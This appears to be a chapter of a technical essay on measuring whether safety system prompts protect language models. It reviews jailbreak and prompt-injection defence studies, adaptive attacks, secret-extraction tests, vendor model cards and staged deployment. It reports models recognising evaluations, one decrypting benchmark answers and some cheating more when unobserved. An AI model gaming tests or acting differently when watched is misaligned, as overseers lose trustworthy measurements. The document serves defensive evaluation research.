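Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, put an attacker inside the tuning loop. Their method, RPO, is the clearest published case of tuning a prompt against an adversarial suite. It produces a defensive text of 20 tokens, which the software adds after the user's message. The tuning uses 25 harmful instructions, three types of attack and two measures:

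attack loss = −log P(harmful answer)

safety loss = −log P(refusal)

P is the probability that the model, here Llama 2, assigns to each reply after reading the attack and the current defensive text. A low loss means a high probability. The program alternates between two steps:

1. For each instruction, it picks the attack with the lowest attack loss, which is the one most likely to get past the current text. It generates new attacks of two types for this purpose and reuses handwritten ones for the third.
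2. It swaps tokens in the defensive text to lower the safety loss on the chosen attacks.

The program ran for 500 rounds of swaps and chose new attacks every 50, so the attacker had about ten chances to respond.

On JailbreakBench, RPO cut the success rate of one type of attack on GPT-4 from 50% to 6%. With RPO, no attack of any of the three types tested succeeded against Llama 2. The gain on GPT-4 was much smaller on HarmBench, where RPO cut the success rate of the same type of attack from 33.8% to 31.2%, a drop of 2.6 points compared with 44 on JailbreakBench. Across four types of attack that the tuning had not used, the average drop on GPT-4 was 1.3 points. The benchmarks contain different requests and use different judges, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap. RPO did better on Vicuna, a model with little safety training, where it cut the average attack success rate on HarmBench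 from 48.0% to 29.6%.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, wanted a defensive text that people could read. Their program rewrites candidate sentences and scores them on whether the model refuses attacks and still answers harmless questions normally. With the defensive text, the average success rate of six fixed attacks fell from 51.5% to 3.8% on Llama 2 and from 98.5% to 2.0% on a Mistral model.

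The winning text for Llama 2 reads, "Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question." The one for Mistral tells the model to begin with an apology if the query relates to "defective components". Neither is a recognisable safety rule, so the gains probably depend on the exact wording.

Xiong and colleagues also let attackers adapt to the defended models. The average success rate for the five attack types used in both Mistral tests rose from 2.4% to 50.7%.

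### Twelve defences under heavier attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences much harder. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Three of the defences were prompts, and the others relied on training, filters or hidden checks. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack method they thought most likely to work and gave it a large computing budget. They also held a competition with more than 500 human attackers and checked the successful attacks by hand.

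The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the 12 defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Two of the prompts were spotlighting and prompt sandwiching. Spotlighting marks part of the input so the model can tell data from instructions, and sandwiching repeats the user's request after untrusted text. Both are mainly meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these prompts, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Human attackers found 265 ways past spotlighting and 178 past sandwiching.

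The third prompt was RPO, which two automated methods beat 96% and 98% of the time. The table compares this with earlier results.

| Test of RPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, known attacks on Llama 2 | 0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, adaptive attacks on Llama 2 | 0% |
| Xiong and colleagues, fixed attacks on Llama 2 | 16.8% |
| Xiong and colleagues, adaptive attacks on Llama 2 | 52.6% |
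| Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks | 96% and 98% |

The numbers aren't strictly comparable because the requests, judges and attacks differ between rows. Still, RPO's developers had run an adaptive test on Llama 2 and found no weakness, while another team found a large one on the same model, so the value of an adaptive test depends on the attacker's skill.

Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the prompt defences and those that worked without them. The prompts had apparently not blocked any particular type. However, the researchers say they did not set out to measure how hard each defence was to break, so a prompt could have considerably increased the number of attempts attackers needed without changing this result.

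### Success depends on the number of attempts

A prompt can be useful and still be breakable. Suppose, as an invented example, that each attempt succeeds 10% of the time with the baseline prompt and 2% with the tuned one. The table shows the chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent.

| Attempts | Baseline prompt | Tuned prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 8 points |
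| 10 | 65% | 18% | 47 points |
| 50 | 99% | 64% | 36 points |
| 200 | 100% | 98% | 2 points |

With the tuned prompt, an attacker needs 50 attempts on average instead of 10. A test with one attempt understates that advantage, and a test with 200 barely shows it. A study that allows a very large number of attempts, like the one by Nasr and colleagues, corresponds to the bottom of the table.

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) ran 300 harmful requests from HarmBench once each, then let another model make up to ten attempts at each request. They ran the same tests on the undefended models, which few studies do. Their self-reminder is a short note placed after the user's message.

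| Model and defence | Fixed test | Ten adaptive attempts | Gain over no defence, fixed then adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 34.0% | 74.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B, self-reminder | 23.3% | 60.3% | 10.7, then 14.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, spotlighting | 20.3% | 56.7% | 13.7, then 17.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 21.7% | 47.7% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, self-reminder | 8.0% | 16.3% | 13.7, then 31.4 points |
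| Llama 3.1 8B, spotlighting | 7.0% | 31.3% | 14.7, then 16.4 points |

Bayoumi and colleagues conclude that fixed tests overstate the protection these defences provide, by a factor of about three on Qwen. With each defensive prompt, adaptive attacks succeeded two to four and a half times as often as fixed ones. But adaptive attacks also succeeded more often without a defensive prompt, and in all four comparisons the prompt lowered the success rate by more percentage points under adaptive attack. The share of otherwise successful attacks that the prompt prevented fell in three of the four comparisons, for example from 68% to 34% for spotlighting on Llama. It stayed about the same for the self-reminder on Llama, at 63% and 66%.

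The fixed test did not distinguish between the two prompts on Llama, but the adaptive test showed that spotlighting was almost twice as easy to beat as the other prompt. A developer who relied on the fixed scores could easily have chosen spotlighting.

The self-reminder did well on Llama, but it also raised refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 8.0% to 22.8%, while refusals of the matching harmful requests rose only from 96.5% to 99.0%. d′ was 3.2 without the reminder and 3.1 with it, so on these requests the model became more likely to refuse but no better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

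Most of the attacker's advantage came from repeated attempts, not from seeing the replies. On a sample of 100 requests to the undefended Qwen model, an attacker that saw the model's replies succeeded on 72, and one that was told only that each attempt had failed succeeded on 70. The attacking model was small, however, and a more capable one might benefit more from the replies.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) found that the attacker's ability made a large difference. The Google DeepMind team tested models rather than prompts, using 100 scenarios in which text was injected to trigger an unrelated action. With 150 queries per scenario, three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, so a developer who had only those attackers would have reported a perfect score. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, it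 succeeded in 13% of the scenarios within 150 queries and in 34% with the full budget of up to 320.

### Prompts that have held up better

Newer studies generally find that adaptive attacks weaken a defence without always defeating it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones.

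*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) tests a strengthened system prompt that told models to trust a solver's verified verdict over other text in their input. Across five models, the prompt cut the average success rate of injected text from 61% to 14%. Two attacks written to counter the new wording raised the rate to 22% and 43%, and a longer search might have found more effective ones.

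*Composable Trust for Language Models* (Shkolnikov, 2026) reports the best result for a tuned set of prompts. The defence uses several calls to an unmodified model. Some calls reduce untrusted text to plain facts before the model answers, and a final set of labels marks which source it should trust most. The model resisted 94% of fixed injections with the defence and 27% without it. With the defence, it resisted 87% of injections from adaptive attackers, including one with a reconstructed copy of part of the defence.

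Shkolnikov doesn't report adaptive attacks on the undefended model. They would presumably work at least as well as the fixed ones, so the gain would be about 60 points or more. His tuning method may have helped, because it limited the length of each prompt and rejected candidates that did worse on unfamiliar forms of attack. The final prompts describe general principles instead of particular attacks. But the adaptive test had only 30 scenarios and a budget of ten, and the margin of error runs from 70% to 95%. The successful attacks also did little damage. For example, one got the model to write a haiku instead of a summary.

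### What a breakable prompt is still worth

Many people who send harmful requests never study the defence. For them, results on held-out and reworded requests are more relevant than the success rate of a well-funded attacker. A developer who relies on this argument needs evidence from real conversations about how often people retry after a refusal, since the experiment with hidden replies suggests that persistence alone can succeed. The developer also needs to know how far successful attacks spread, because Xie and colleagues got their jailbreaks from a public website where anyone could copy someone else's attack.

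A prompt might also deter attackers by slowing them down. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) provide some of the few direct measurements in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro, switched off its safety filters, and had another copy of the model try to extract the secrets. The attacker made ten attacks per round and used the results to plan the next round. The table shows how long each prompt lasted before a serious leak.

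| Defence in the prompt | Rounds until a serious leak |
|---|---|
| None | about 9 |
| Rules against revealing secrets | 49 |
| Marks around the user's message | 84 |
| Stated order of priority | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends | 277 |

The longest-lasting prompt multiplied the attacker's work by about 30. In a test of only 25 rounds, all four prompts would have seemed to protect the secrets fairly well.

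However, the table seems to rest on one campaign per prompt, and times to a first success vary widely. If every round had the same chance of success, two campaigns against equally good prompts would differ by a factor of 31 or more about 6% of the time, and by a factor of 1.7 or more, the gap between the second and third rows, about three quarters of the time. The results make it plausible that prompts slow an attacker down, but they can't rank the four prompts. Ten or more campaigns per prompt would give a much better estimate. Deep and colleagues mostly work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

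The same study supports using a prompt as one layer of defence among several, but it also shows why each layer needs its own test. A filter that blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, with or without the other defences. The study scored leaks by searching for the same kind of exact match, so both the filter and the scoring would miss a secret the model had spelled out letter by letter or encoded.

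Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. But when they removed the filter and kept all the other defences, 5,000 attacks extracted only fragments of the instructions and none of the secrets. The remaining defences included a classifier that screened messages before they reached the model, so this result can't be credited to the prompts alone.

Combining two prompts may add little protection because they fail on the same requests. In the Qwen experiment by Bayoumi and colleagues, 73% of the requests that got past spotlighting also got past the self-reminder. On the fixed test, combining the two lowered attack success only from 20.3% to 18.3%. Having the model also review its own reply in a fresh context lowered it to 9.7%.

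Even with that review, adaptive attacks succeeded on 45.0% of requests on Qwen and 11.7% on Llama. The researchers didn't test the review without the prompts, so how much the prompts add to the full defence is unknown, but they caused most of its wrongful refusals. To justify keeping a prompt as a layer of defence, a developer should attack the complete system with and without the prompt.

### Giving both prompts the same attacker

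The re-test compares the baseline and tuned prompts under equal pressure. For the imaginary bank, the attacker's goal might be to get help entering someone else's account. The procedure has five steps:

1. State what the attacker knows and can spend. This includes whether they see only replies or also the model's internals, which model or people carry out the attacks, how many attempts they get and how much computing time they use.
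2. Show the attacker the full text of the prompt under attack. Computer security has long assumed that attackers know a system's design, and system prompts often leak. Users extracted Bing Chat's in 2023.
3. Attack each prompt from scratch with the same effort. Replaying attacks developed against one prompt can make the other look safer than it is. When Bayoumi and colleagues replayed attacks that had beaten a defended Qwen model, only 7% worked on Llama behind the same defence.
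4. Check that the attack method works by trying it on a system with a known weakness. In *RAISED* (2026), an automated attacker made no progress against most combinations of model and defence. The researchers declined to count this as robustness, because the program had never received a signal it could learn from.
5. Record every attempt, and have people check the apparent successes. An attacker who tries thousands of messages may find errors in the judge instead of weaknesses in the prompt.

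The main result should be a curve showing the share of requests broken after 1, 10, 100 or more attempts with each system prompt. If at least half of the requests break, the developer can also report the median number of attempts to the first success. A request still unbroken after all 100 attempts should count as "more than 100", because leaving it out would make the defence look weaker and recording it as 100 would count a failed attack as a success.

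Both prompts also need repeated runs. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated their attacks on 100 requests, the totals stayed the same but about a quarter of the individual outcomes changed.

This kind of test is practical at a small scale. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes per request on one consumer graphics card, so ten attempts at each of 100 requests with two prompts would take about 13 hours on similar models. Human attackers cost more, but they can find attacks that a program misses. On a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the human competitors, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

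If the developer edits the prompt to stop the attacks that got through, the attacker needs to see the new prompt and start again with a full budget.

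## Comparing test results with deployed systems

All the re-tests so far have taken place outside the deployed product. A deployed chatbot may also have filters, other instructions and a banner with helplines, and its users send messages that nobody chose for a test. To learn whether better test results mean better responses for those users, a developer has to test the whole system and then monitor it in use. Some companies publish such results, but few give enough figures to work out what the system prompt contributed.

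### Half of a comparison

In 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok models, relied heavily on the system prompt for safety. Its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes a prompt with a policy on which requests to refuse and a warning about jailbreaks. xAI sent the model thousands of harmful requests in six languages, both with and without jailbreaks, and used another model to judge the replies. It also ran two public test suites for agents: AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out malicious tasks, and AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can divert an agent from its assigned task.

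xAI reports that the policy "greatly reduces" harmful answers and that the warning does the same for successful attacks. But it gives figures only with the prompt in place, so readers can't tell whether the prompt prevented most failures or just the last few. xAI also reports that the policy made refusals more precise, without giving a refusal rate for harmless requests. The table follows the same measures into two later cards.

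| Unsafe rate | Grok 4, August 2025 | Grok 4 Fast, September 2025 | Grok 4.20, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With a jailbreak in the user's message | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| With a jailbreak in the system message | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| AgentHarm | 14% | 8% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | 2% | 0% | 33% |

The first three rows come from xAI's own fixed set of single messages. All three models score close to zero on it, so the set can no longer show much improvement. The agent results changed far more. By April 2026 xAI was training the refusal policy into the model, using both harmful and harmless requests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) doesn't specify whether a safety prompt was in place during the tests, so the jump on AgentDojo could come from the model, the prompt or the test setup.

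Grok 4.20 also follows system prompts more closely than earlier versions, and xAI says this caused a new weakness. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, the model cooperated in 32% of xAI's audit scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4.

xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6, from August, has no results for either agent suite. It covers the production safeguards as a whole, including training, the system prompt and, on some products, filters. The jailbreak tests now include multi-turn attacks, and xAI keeps updating them. On the standard jailbreaks, the unsafe rate fell from 0.73% for Grok 4.5 to 0.04%. On StrongREJECT, a public suite, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. One possible reason is that xAI patches the failures it finds on its own set, which would make that set part of the tuning.

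xAI's cards contain one numerical comparison with and without an instruction, and it concerns honesty. For xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), the company added a few sentences telling the model to answer truthfully and, if asked to present false information, to remind the user of the truth. On MASK, a public set of 1,000 questions that put pressure on a model to lie, the rate of dishonest answers fell from 47% to 21% with reasoning switched on and from 63% to 54% with it off.

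Chance can't explain such large differences, but the instruction describes almost exactly the situation in the test, so it may work less well elsewhere. Some of the answers counted as lies may also have been role-play. xAI later stopped counting obvious role-play as dishonesty, and Grok 4.6 scored only 1.9% under the new rules. The prompt xAI deployed with Grok 4 Fast didn't contain the honesty instruction, so users didn't get this gain by default.

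### An outside test with three prompts

In July 2025, SplxAI, a firm that sells security testing for AI systems, ran a test close to xAI's missing comparison. It ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios against Grok 4 with no system prompt, with a basic prompt like one an ordinary software company might write, and with a prompt from a hardening tool. According to CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok’s newest model is a huge mistake*, Grok 4 scored 0.3% for security and 0.42% for safety without a prompt. The basic prompt raised these scores to 90% and 98%, and the hardened prompt raised them only slightly further.

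The firm profits from alarming results, but its finding agrees with xAI's statement that the prompt made a large difference. The finding also shows why the choice of baseline matters. A developer who compared the hardened prompt with no prompt would report a security gain of 90 points or more, but the basic prompt alone achieved almost all of that gain.

OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33% and 18% without a prompt, so a safety prompt had less room to raise its scores. CyberScoop gives no results for harmless requests, so some of the gain may come from over-refusal. It also doesn't report whether the testers adapted their attacks to each prompt.

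### A patch after an incident

Public use revealed two other faults in Grok 4 that month. When users asked for its surname, the model searched the web and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion on a subject, it sometimes looked up the views of xAI or its founder, Elon Musk, and aligned its answer with those views.

In response, xAI changed Grok's system prompt (Willison, 2025). It instructed Grok to rely on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added that this applied even when a user asked for a search, which suggests someone had found a gap in the first wording.

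xAI said that it was monitoring the model, but it published no before-and-after test of either edit. The August model card doesn't fill the gap. It includes a test of political bias, which asks the same question with the two sides swapped, and xAI reports without figures that the system prompt reduced the bias. That is a different fault from looking up the founder's opinions.

A re-test of the patch would repeat the original questions, along with reworded versions, under both the old and new prompts. It would also include questions that do need a search, such as what reviewers thought of Grok's latest update, because the new rule could easily stop the model from answering them.

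### Testing without the prompt, then with it

Anthropic left out Claude's system prompt when it tested how its Claude 4.5 models handle conversations about suicide and self-harm, to get "a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies". Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk and in 86% of multi-turn scenarios. Anthropic also took real conversations that users had shared as feedback, some of which older models had handled badly, and had the newer models continue them. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%.

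Test results without a system prompt are useful for judging whether training worked, and for companies that build on the API without Anthropic's prompt. But they don't describe the claude.ai app, where the model has a system prompt and a classifier can display a banner with helplines. Testing only with the prompt, as xAI did in 2025, describes an app better but doesn't show how the model behaves when a customer leaves the prompt out.

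Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) has a table with two figures in each cell. The first is for the API without a system prompt, and the second is for the model with the claude.ai prompt.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages, harmless reply | 97.98% → 99.17% | 97.43% → 97.78% | 98.18% → 98.68% |
| Harmless messages, refused | 0.36% → 0.49% | 0.31% → 0.34% | 0.40% → 0.91% |
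| Self-harm conversations, appropriate throughout | 58% → 78% | 44% → 72% | 70% → 82% |
| Child-safety conversations, appropriate throughout | 91% → 95% | 83% → 97% | 95% → 84% |

The prompt seems to matter little on single messages, because the scores are already close to 100%. In conversations about self-harm, the prompt raised Opus 4.8's score by 20 points. The margins of error are 12 to 14 points, about what you'd expect from 50 conversations, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

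Sonnet 4.6 scored 11 points lower on child safety with the prompt. The margins of error are 3 and 6 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic doesn't explain it. The prompt may suit some models better than others, as Litvak's repaired prompt did.

The comparison measures the effect of the whole prompt, but Anthropic had recently edited only part of it. Its experts had noticed that Opus 4.8 gave long-winded replies to people in distress, speculated about their feelings and presented itself as always available. Anthropic added or strengthened instructions against these habits and reports that each became less common with the prompt applied. It doesn't give separate scores for the old and new wording, or say whether it checked the prompt on conversations that hadn't been used to guide the edit.

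Later cards follow a similar pattern. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had regressed in discussions of suicide and self-harm, and it addressed most of the regression by updating the claude.ai prompt. The following month, Anthropic reported that the prompt's safety instructions improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests in single messages and conversations.

Scores from different reports are hard to compare. Without a system prompt, Opus 4.5 scored 86% on self-harm conversations and the newer Opus 4.8 scored 58%. Before testing Opus 4.8, Anthropic had replaced the model that plays the user with a more persuasive one and the judge with a slightly stricter one, so the lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse. Even the claude.ai column doesn't cover the whole product, because Anthropic ran these tests without the monitoring and other safeguards it adds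 at deployment.

### How a hard suite can exaggerate the risk

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared test results with real use of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. The test used 30 published prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, each run 100 times, and 6.2% of Ash's replies were harmful. The figure rose to 12.3% when a follow-up message gave an innocent-sounding reason for the request.

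The researchers then audited 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. They found three (0.015%) in which a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources, and none of the three involved suicide.

Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Every test prompt was risky, whereas a judge model flagged only 800 of the real conversations as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Among those, the failure rate was 0.38%. The tests also used the chatbot's model alone, but the deployed product has a separate classifier that can display a crisis banner, which caught 456 of the flagged conversations.

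The definitions of failure differed too. In another test set, Ash gave direct answers to 11.3% of questions about suicide, compared with 54 to 68% for three versions of GPT-5. Some of those questions ask for public statistics or how to help a friend, and answering these directly is usually fine. The audit counted only missing crisis resources as failures.

The audit probably missed some failures. Psychologists reviewed only conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not. They therefore didn't see cries for help that the judge missed, or check whether the chatbot's own reply was harmful when the banner appeared. For the second half of the sample, the researchers also sent a conversation for review only if three of the judge's four runs flagged it, up from one. They call the 0.38% a lower bound. The study is good evidence that test scores can't be read as rates of harm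 in use, but weaker evidence of how safe Ash is.

A developer can estimate the rate in use by weighting each kind of message by how common it is:

deployed unsafe rate = sum of (share of real messages × unsafe rate) over all kinds of message

In this invented example, the imaginary bank's suite has equal numbers of two kinds of difficult message.

| Kind of message | Share of suite | Share of real messages | Unsafe, baseline prompt | Unsafe, tuned prompt |
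|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open attempt to get into another person's account | 50% | 0.1% | 40% | 4% |
| Ambiguous question about a relative's account | 50% | 2% | 10% | 8% |
| Everything else | 0% | 97.9% | 0% | 0% |
| **Whole suite** | | | 25% | 6% |
| **All real messages** | | | 0.24% | 0.16% |

The suite makes the baseline look about a hundred times as dangerous as it is in real use, and it also exaggerates the benefit of tuning. The tuned prompt removes 76% of failures on the suite but only 32% of those in real use, because it mostly fixes failures on the kind of message that customers rarely send.

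A test suite can also be too easy. Stamatis and colleagues ran a set of plainly unsafe requests on GPT-5, with and without a safety prompt. In each of two areas of harm, all 2,000 replies were safe in both conditions, so the set could not have shown any benefit from the prompt. Real messages can be much less explicit. One user of Ash had invented a code of shapes and colours for thoughts of self-harm. The classifier missed the coded messages, but the chatbot recognised them and offered help.

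### When a model recognises the test

A suite can also mislead because the model treats it differently from real use, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In xAI's audits, the 2025 models Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 mentioned being tested in 10% and 8% of cases, and Grok 4.20 in 9%. xAI cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that, in a test of web research, the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

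Anthropic has since looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scores how far any such awareness shaped what the model did. By that measure, awareness affected a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) cites these figures in the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that awareness is more common than the company believes.

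The blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment that put two Claude models in an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line to the prompt, which said the environment was part of a benchmark, cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the results very tentative because the experiment took only a couple of days and the comparison uses one environment. Still, the 27-point drop is hard to dismiss, since the added line didn't forbid anything.

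Suppose a program tries hundreds of prompts, and a few of them happen to mention audits, reviewers or compliance checks. If the model behaves more carefully when a prompt suggests it is being tested, those prompts will tend to score higher. The gain may be real, since the deployed prompt will contain the same words, which may make the model careful there too. But it would depend on the model still treating those words as signs of a test while it answers ordinary customers, and a newer model might not.

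Test awareness can also hide a real gain from tuning. If the model recognises the suite's messages as tests even with the baseline prompt, it may behave well under both prompts, and the tuning will seem to make no difference.

A developer can check for both problems by running the baseline and tuned prompts on the suite with and without a line saying that this is a test. If the baseline prompt does much better with the line, the model behaves differently under test, and the suite's unsafe rates may be poor estimates of the rates in real use. If the tuned prompt's advantage also disappears, the tuning may have worked partly by making the model suspect a test, though the line might instead have left few failures for the tuning to fix. Real customer messages, used with permission, make better test items because they give the model fewer signs of a test.

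### Releasing the tuned prompt in stages

The most direct evidence comes from running both prompts with real users at the same time. A staged release limits the damage if the tuned prompt is worse.

1. Run the tuned prompt in the background on recent messages, without showing anyone its replies. This works for only one reply at a time, because the customer's next message responds to what the baseline prompt produced.
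2. Give the tuned prompt to a small random share of users, perhaps 1%, and leave the rest on the baseline.
3. Increase the share in steps, as long as unsafe replies and wrongful refusals stay below limits set in advance.
4. Keep a few users on the baseline for some weeks after the launch, so that the comparison continues.

The developer should assign prompts to users, not to individual messages. Otherwise, someone who gets a refusal can send the message again and reach the other prompt. Both prompts also need to run at the same time. If the bank compared this week's failures with last week's, a wave of fraud or a change in its fees could cause a difference unrelated to the prompt.

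A live comparison needs a lot of traffic because failures are rare. The bank would need about 55,000 messages with each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop in its failure rate from 0.24% to 0.16% at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if a few users sent many of the messages.

The judge's mistakes matter more in deployment than on a suite. A judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of safe replies would raise about 275 false alarms in 55,000 messages, roughly twice the 132 real failures expected with the baseline prompt. In the audit of Ash, the psychologists found no risk of suicide or self-harm in 264 of the 344 conversations they reviewed. People therefore have to check replies blind, as on a suite. They should also read a random sample of unflagged replies and of refusals, because a customer who is wrongly refused may leave without complaining.

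Live comparison is unsuitable for the most serious harms, because they happen too rarely to give useful counts and nobody should wait for one to learn which prompt is better. For these harms, the developer has to rely on the earlier re-tests and use monitoring to catch failures that the tests did not cover.

### After a model update

A prompt can work differently on a new version of the model, so the developer should rerun the old tests on both versions, as OpenAI did after updating ChatGPT's default model in October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the August version on sensitive conversations. OpenAI reports that the update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80%. A change of that size could easily outweigh the effect of a prompt, or leave the prompt with little to improve.

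To find out what the tuned wording still contributes, the developer needs to test the new model with the full prompt and again with that wording removed. If the developer also wants to use a newer judge, that judge should score both sets of replies.

Test results sometimes show that a safeguard can be removed. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, used to add a reminder whenever it read a file, telling the model to consider whether the contents were malicious. Anthropic first removed the reminder for models on which it had no measurable security benefit. By the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic had concluded that the reminder had no such benefit on any model in Claude Code, and removed it entirely.
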